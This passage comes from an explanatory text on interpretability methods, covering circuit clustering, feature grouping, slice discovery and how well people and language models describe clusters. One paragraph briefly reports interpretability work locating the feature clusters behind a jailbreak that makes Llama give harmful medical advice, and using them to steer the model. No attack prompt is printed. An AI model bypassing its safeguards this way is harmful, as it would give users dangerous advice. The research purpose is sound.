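With many graphs, the analyst can make a table with one row per prompt and one column per internal component. Clustering the rows finds prompts that the model handles in a similar way, as SpRAy groups images, while clustering the columns finds components with similar roles. A cluster of components makes a large graph easier to read, but it is not a separate prediction strategy, because the model may use all of the clusters to produce a single answer.

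### Families of prompts

Researchers usually describe one circuit for a whole task, averaged over many prompts. Friedman and Song likewise assume that different phrasings belong together when they pool scores over several of them. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* by tracing a separate circuit for every prompt.

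They had three models, GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, complete sentences such as "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the answer is "Kelly". They wrote 15 templates with different wording and used each with the recipient named either first or second in the opening clause. With 100 examples of each combination, this made 3,000 prompts. They traced a circuit whenever the model gave the correct name.

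The tracing method, ACC++, concentrates on attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. A head's attention weight determines how strongly one position reads from another. The method works backwards from the answer:

1. It finds the components that directly raise the output for the correct name.
2. For each attention head among them, it splits what earlier components contributed into separate directions, called signals.
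3. It uses Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight.
4. It removes the strongest signals one by one until the weight falls below a threshold.
5. It adds the removed signals to the circuit as links, then repeats the procedure for the components that sent them.

A circuit can then be written as a binary vector, with a 1 for every component it contains and a 0 for every other one. If A and B are the sets of components in two circuits, the Jaccard distance between them is

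d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The distance between two circuits is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no components. Components missing from both circuits don't count, which matters because each circuit uses only a small part of the model. Franco and colleagues grouped the vectors by hierarchical clustering.

They tried three kinds of component: the heads and other parts of the model, the links between these parts, and the links together with the signal each link carries. The third kind, the most detailed, gave the clearest clusters. Suppose two circuits have the same three links, but one link carries a different signal in each circuit. If the analyst records only links, the distance between the circuits is 0. If the analyst also records signals, the circuits share two components out of four, so the distance is 0.5. In GPT-2, one important attention head appears in the circuits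 for both name orders but receives very different signals in each, so a list of heads would not show the difference.

GPT-2's clusters split cleanly by the order of the names, while Pythia's followed the wording of the templates. Gemma's clusters matched neither property well, and its circuits from the same template were hardly more alike than circuits from the whole dataset. The researchers knew the templates independently of the clustering, so the matches in GPT-2 and Pythia are good evidence that these clusters are not arbitrary. The difference between GPT-2 and Pythia also shows that results from one model may not carry over to another of similar size and design.

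The circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in its family represents that family. The model used this circuit for some prompt, whereas an average of the binary vectors could combine components that never occur together.

Comparing a representative from each of two families shows how different the families are. In Pythia, Franco and colleagues compared a template about people working somewhere with one about people commuting. The two circuits largely used the same attention heads for the same purposes, but with different words, such as "computer" in one and "snack" in the other. Clusters can therefore separate prompts by wording even when most of the mechanism is the same.

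The GPT-2 families seem to differ more. Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe each signal from texts where it was strong. When the recipient's name comes second, several heads mark it as the "second item in a parallel pair", and another head writes the same mark at the end of the prompt. A later head matches the two marks and copies the name to the output. When the recipient's name comes first, this mark would pick out the wrong name, and the circuit uses more general features of parallel sentences.

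A language model tested the descriptions by judging whether each one fitted texts with a strong signal better than it fitted random texts. After correction for multiple testing, the descriptions passed for 63% of the signals in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. The researchers present this test as a way to separate meaningful signals from noise, not as a measure of how good a description is.

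The tracing involves a kind of intervention, because it calculates how the attention weight would change without a signal. This shows that the signal affects the head's attention, but not that "second item in a parallel pair" describes the signal correctly. An analyst could test that description by adding the signal to the first person in a sentence and checking whether the model then chooses that person. The families describe only correct answers, so an auditor looking for the causes of errors would also have to trace the failures.

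### Groups of features

To read an attribution graph, researchers usually sort its features into groups by hand and give each group a name, such as "Texas" or "say Austin". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated both steps. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used individual neurons as the features. A neuron with activation a gets the score

α = a · ∂T/∂a

where T is the sum of the model's five largest outputs. The derivative comes from a variant of LRP. The software keeps the neurons that score above 0.5% of T.

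Next, it gives each neuron two lists of numbers for every prompt. The input list records how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output list records how much the neuron contributed to each possible answer. Researchers often describe a neuron from the text immediately around where it is active. This practice can miss the influence of more distant tokens, because Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explained activations well only in the first three layers.

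Two neurons belong together if both lists are similar. The software calculates the cosine similarity of the input lists (p) and of the output lists (q), sets negative values to zero, and combines them with the harmonic mean:

s = 2pq / (p + q)

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, s is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. If the neurons respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions, q is negative and s is zero. The software averages s over the prompts in which both neurons appear and applies spectral clustering to the averages. The researchers choose the number of clusters.

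### Compact clusters and correct descriptions

One common measure of a clustering is the silhouette score. If a is an input's or feature's average distance to the rest of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the score is 0.75. The average over all members is close to 1 for compact, well-separated clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones.

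Clusters with a high silhouette score can still be misinterpreted. In the earlier example of a medical model that adds the same amount of risk for every smoker, the SHAP values for smoking form two clusters with a perfect score of 1, although the model uses one formula for everybody. The score also depends on the chosen distance. When the analyst uses the same distance for clustering and scoring, a high score shows only that the clusters are compact and well separated under that distance.

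Arora and colleagues therefore added two measures. The size variation is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their average, and a high value means that a few large clusters dominate. The other measure is the share of feature pairs within a cluster that have opposite effects on every answer. These are results for 64 clusters in the state-capitals task:

| Method | Silhouette (higher is better) | Size variation (lower is better) | Opposing pairs (lower is better) |
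|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised Laplacian | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.0% |
| Harmonic mean, unnormalised Laplacian | 0.20 | 3.05 | 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, unnormalised Laplacian | 0.27 | 2.04 | 5.2% |
| k-means on the combined lists | 0.02 | 4.16 | 10.3% |

The ordinary mean with the unnormalised Laplacian has the higher silhouette score, but it produces very unequal clusters and puts some opposing features together. Arora and colleagues prefer the harmonic mean with the normalised Laplacian. Its silhouette score of 0.19 is low, which means many features lie near the boundary between clusters and their assignment may not be stable.

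ADAG names each cluster by giving a language model the cluster's average input or output list and asking for a description. The measures above do not cover these descriptions. To test them, ADAG gives another language model the description and the prompts, but not the real scores, and has it predict the scores. ADAG rates the description by the correlation between the predicted and real scores.

On eight clusters from the state-capitals task, the model's descriptions of inputs had an average correlation of 0.77, about the same as the 0.78 for human descriptions. For descriptions of effects on the output, the averages were 0.81 for the model and 0.65 for humans. Some of the model's descriptions were still poor. For the inputs of the "say Austin" cluster, the model's description scored 0.44 and the human one 0.67.

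This test comes closer to checking the meaning of a cluster, but it has a selection problem. ADAG generates several descriptions, scores them all and keeps the best one. If the reported score comes from the same prompts used to choose the description, it is inflated by luck. Scoring the chosen description on new prompts would avoid this. It would also help separate descriptions that fit the original prompts equally well. For example, "Texas" and "states in the southern US" might lead to the same predictions on the original prompts but different ones on a question about Atlanta.

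A stronger test, known as steering, is to change the features and observe the answer. Arora and colleagues report finding clusters responsible for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets Llama to give harmful medical advice, and using these clusters to steer the model. Successful steering shows that the features affect the output, but it supports a description of them only if the output changes in the way the description predicts. If a cluster represents Texas, replacing its activity with that of the corresponding cluster for California should change the answer from Austin to Sacramento, not just make Austin less likely.

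A language model could also group the features without a clustering algorithm. Two-step questions like the one about Dallas would be a convenient test, because their intermediate answer is known and a person can mark each label right or wrong. However, a language model that knows Dallas is in Texas could supply the label "Texas" from the question alone. Giving it the same questions with features from an unrelated graph would show how many labels it could guess this way.

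## What people read into clusters

The last step of a cluster analysis is to describe each cluster from some of its members, for instance as "photographs with a caption". This description also implies that photographs outside the cluster don't have captions, so it can be wrong even if every photograph in the cluster has one.

Suppose a dataset contains 240 photographs with a caption. In 48 of them, the caption is in the bottom corner and has most of the relevance, and in the other 192 the relevance is on the object. The 48 heatmaps form a cluster with those of two uncaptioned photographs whose relevance is also mostly in that corner. An analyst who sees that 96% of the cluster's members have a caption might conclude that the model relies on captions. But that conclusion depends on the share of captioned photographs with most of their relevance on the caption, which is only 20%.

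### A controlled study of descriptions

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often such descriptions are correct, using clusters of errors instead of attributions. Slice discovery algorithms look for sets of similar inputs, called slices, on which a model often fails. A developer then looks at a slice and forms a hypothesis, for example that the model misses stop signs in snow.

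The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in everyday photographs. They chose five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and produced four sets of photographs of each with each of these methods:

- DOMINO clusters photographs using the model's predictions, the correct labels and CLIP, a separate network that measures how similar images and texts are in meaning.
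- PlaneSpot clusters them using the model's own internal activity and its confidence.
- The baseline picks photographs at random from those in which the model missed the object.

Fifteen computer science students with some machine learning experience each described 12 of the 60 sets, without knowing which method had produced them. They saw 20 photographs per set, with the errors marked. They also selected the photographs that fitted their description and rated how hard the set was to describe. Three students described each set, which gave 180 descriptions.

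To score a description, the researchers used CLIP to find photographs of the same object that resembled the description, then selected up to 40 that actually fitted it. They compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 photographs closest to a plain description such as "a photo of broccoli". A description counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the photographs that fitted it. They left out 44 descriptions for which they found fewer than 15 photographs.

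| Method | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

The students found the sets from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors, but only the difference between DOMINO and random errors was statistically significant in the share of correct descriptions. Overall, 51% of descriptions were correct, though two other ways of choosing the comparison photographs gave 37% and 68%. DOMINO had the highest share of correct descriptions and random errors the lowest under all three methods.

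Sets that looked coherent were no more likely to lead to correct descriptions. Among descriptions of the algorithms' sets, the correlation between how many photographs fitted a description and whether it was correct was 0.06. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall. With only 87 descriptions, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.27, but even then coherence would be a poor guide to correctness.

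Johnson and colleagues suggest that the search for errors is the cause. An algorithm that looks for high error rates tends to pick the failures from a group and leave out the successes. The developer then treats the high error rate as evidence about the whole group, which is a form of double dipping.

Some newer methods still rely on coherence. *CB-SLICE* (2026) ranks slices by how similar their members and their errors are, and *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) proposes a coherence measure for judging slice discovery algorithms when nobody knows the true groups. Such scores can help a developer decide which slices to read first, but the descriptions still need checking.

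The students also disagreed about what they saw. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' sets, including one that they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the sets, all three descriptions were different. The researchers counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so, so these figures are a cautious estimate of the disagreement.

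### From error clusters to attribution clusters

SpRAy groups images by where their relevance falls, without using the model's errors, so it has no particular tendency to collect failures. It can leave out images that show the same thing but have their relevance elsewhere. A description of an attribution cluster can therefore exaggerate how often the model relies on a feature, as in the caption example.

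Accuracy is often the wrong measure for attribution clusters. A source tag helps a classifier find horses, so the classifier may be more accurate on photographs with the tag. To test a description such as "the model relies on the tag", the analyst should measure the tag's relevance, or the effect of removing it, across all photographs that have one.

Disagreement between readers probably carries over too, but how much is uncertain. Heatmaps show people where to look, which could make their descriptions more alike but could also make a wrong description more convincing. Johnson and colleagues point out that experts such as doctors may interpret images from their own field differently from students looking at everyday photographs.

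### Testing a description on every sample that fits

Suppose a model is 90% accurate overall, and an algorithm finds a cluster of 40 images on which the model is only 30% accurate. All 40 were taken at night, so the developer concludes that the model fails at night. The developer then checks all 400 night images in the dataset and finds that the model is 88% accurate on them. That is little more than one standard error below 90%, so night images may be no harder than others.

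The cluster contains 28 of the 48 errors on night images. The other 360 night images contain only 20 errors, an accuracy of 94%. This figure is also misleading, because the algorithm has already put more than half of the errors in the cluster. The 88% accuracy on all night images does not depend on how the algorithm divided them. New night images would be an even better test, because the developer thought of the description after seeing errors in this dataset.

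Finding all the samples that fit can be difficult. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports that searching a set of hotel reviews for the word "location" returned 6% of the reviews about location. A longer list of expressions, written after reading many of these reviews, still returned only 65%.

Their tool, SemSlicer, instead uses a language model to check whether each text fits the description. In the best automatic version, a large model labels eight examples, which a smaller model then uses as a guide to label the whole dataset. Labelling 6,000 online comments for one description took about 15 minutes and cost $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

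Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups of texts with known members. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of selected texts that belong to the group and the share of the group's texts that the tool selected. The average score was 72%, but SemSlicer identified all seven groups on which the models under test did significantly worse than average, with one false alarm.

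Imperfect selection can be good enough because wrongly included texts usually only dilute a difference, so a large problem remains visible, though a small one could disappear. For example, if 70% of the selected texts belong to the group, and the model is 60% accurate on these and 90% accurate on the rest, the measured accuracy is 69% instead of 60%.

Collecting the samples can also show that the description doesn't mean what its author intended. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and found that many merely contained words like "he" or "she". The researcher wanted texts about power imbalances, so Yang and colleagues ran the tool again with that description.

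For object detection, *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) skips the clustering and starts from descriptions. A language model proposes hypotheses such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and a second model that takes images as input scores how well each object fits. If a hypothesis is correct, errors should become more common as the score rises. On a benchmark of errors sorted by experts, the top ten results had a precision of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for earlier methods.

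However, their main test uses the steepest slope found among many short stretches of the ranked objects. A stretch may contain as few as five objects, so chance alone could produce a steep slope somewhere. Their alternative test, which requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation, is more convincing in principle.

### Writing down the expected attribution

Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023) address a related problem with heatmaps in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*. People who read heatmaps can show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A doctor who sees a heatmap highlight fat in the liver may assume that the model recognises fatty liver disease, because the doctor does.

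They propose writing the hypothesis in the form "if A, then B", where A is a condition on the input and B is the expected attribution. For a model that judges whether a road scene is dangerous, A could be "the image shows a pedestrian and a zebra crossing", and B could be "at least 80% of the attribution is on the crossing". The analyst then calculates the hypothesis's validity:

validity = P(B | A)

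Validity is the share of inputs meeting condition A that have the expected attribution, B. In the caption example, if B means that most of the relevance is on the caption, the validity is 20%.

Validity depends on the threshold, since a crossing with 79% of the attribution counts as a failure and one with 81% as a success. Cinà and colleagues therefore also choose a reference input that satisfies the hypothesis and calculate the median distance between its attribution and those of the other inputs. A small median means the model's attributions are consistently close to the reference. They also measure how well this distance separates inputs that satisfy the hypothesis from those that do not.

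The distance must include only the features that the hypothesis is about. In an experiment with simulated data, the median distance was 0.20 with an unrelated feature included and 0.09 without it.

In another experiment, the researchers compared two language models that answer questions about a passage. They planted a bias in one by training it only on passages with the answer in the first sentence, and trained the other on passages with answers throughout. They hypothesized that at least half of the attribution would be on the first sentence. The biased model's attributions were consistently close to the reference, while the other model's varied much more, so the method detected the bias.

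Cinà and colleagues also studied a network that judges whether a red shape is big or small compared with the other shapes in the picture. The correct answer depends only on the red shape, the largest shape and the smallest one. The network was 91.5% accurate, but these shapes together generally received less than half of the attribution. The researchers conclude that this proves the network relies on spurious correlations. The result doesn't prove this, because they added up absolute SHAP values, and small random errors in thousands of background pixels can add up to a large total. Moving or resizing the other shapes without changing the correct answer would be a better test.

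Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the attributions describe the model faithfully, and that its results can change with the wording of the hypothesis. The analyst should therefore choose A, B and the threshold before seeing the attributions, as with other tests.

### How people and language models name clusters

Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025), in *ProxAnn*, gave people seven documents and 15 keywords from a text cluster and asked them to name its category. Participants then rated how well seven other documents fitted their chosen name. The researchers recruited at least four people for each of 48 clusters, 24 of Wikipedia articles and 24 of summaries of US congressional bills.

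On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, average agreement between the ratings was 0.55 to 0.71 for the Wikipedia clusters, depending on the algorithm, and only 0.31 to 0.37 for the bills. In a pilot study with clusters built from Wikipedia's known categories, it was 0.80. People can therefore name a category consistently when there is a clear one, and disagreement often means that a cluster is too broad or mixes several themes.

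The best language models did the same task about as well as a randomly chosen participant. But Hoyle and colleagues warn that a language model replaces only one person, so it doesn't reveal the disagreement that would expose a poor cluster. They also tested a popular automatic measure of coherence, based on how often a cluster's keywords occur together. It barely correlated with how well the clusters matched people's ratings.

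The choice of examples can make a cluster look more coherent than it is. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 four sentences from one cluster and one from another, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded about 94% of the time when the four sentences came from the centre of the cluster, but only 72% to 77% when they were random members. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Analysts who label clusters from their most typical members, as the PCX display encourages, should look at random members too.

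Language models also do much better on synthetic data than on real data. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) compares how language models and human annotators group errors in generated text. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the adjusted Rand index was between 0.63 and 0.83 on synthetic data but only 0.13 to 0.17 on real data. Their agreement with the annotators' descriptions of the error types also fell, from about 0.7 to 0.4 or less.

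Some tests of cluster names are easy to pass. In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025), annotators saw papers from each of 50 clusters and had to pick the right label from a list that also contained random labels. A label such as "plant biology" would probably pass this test even if ten neighbouring clusters were also about plants. *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering* (2025), a study of Twitter profiles, found that profiles became harder to match to the right cluster name as the number of clusters grew.

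A stricter test is to assign every document to the description it resembles most and compare the result with the original clusters. *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026) applies this test to clusters of research papers and scores the match with the adjusted Rand index. If a description is too broad, papers from other clusters are assigned to it and the score falls. Fluent wording alone does not raise the score. This matters because *LangLasso* (2026), which presents a tool that describes clusters with a language model, lists persuasive but inaccurate language among the tool's main risks, along with invented features and exaggerated trends.

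### Using clusters to find hypotheses

These problems matter much less if the analyst treats a description only as something to test. In Johnson and colleagues' study, participants arrived at a correct description about twice as often from DOMINO's sets as from random errors. A developer who tests every description would therefore waste fewer tests with DOMINO, and each wasted test on text would cost less than two dollars at SemSlicer's prices.

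An exploratory cluster can be useful without being stable or statistically significant. The small aeroplane cluster that revealed the padding shortcut was useful because it led Lapuschkin and colleagues to edit the images. Disagreement between readers can help too, because three people who describe the same cluster differently provide three hypotheses to test.

This approach works less well when tests take a lot of work. Checking a hypothesis about brain scans may require a specialist to label hundreds of scans or edit them convincingly. The analyst then has to choose which hypotheses to test, and can pick one based on a coherent but misleading cluster over a better one. Several participants in Johnson and colleagues' study wanted to see more photographs while writing their descriptions. The researchers suggest that tools should look for counterexamples, such as night images that the model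 classified correctly, so that users can discard a wrong hypothesis before running a full test.
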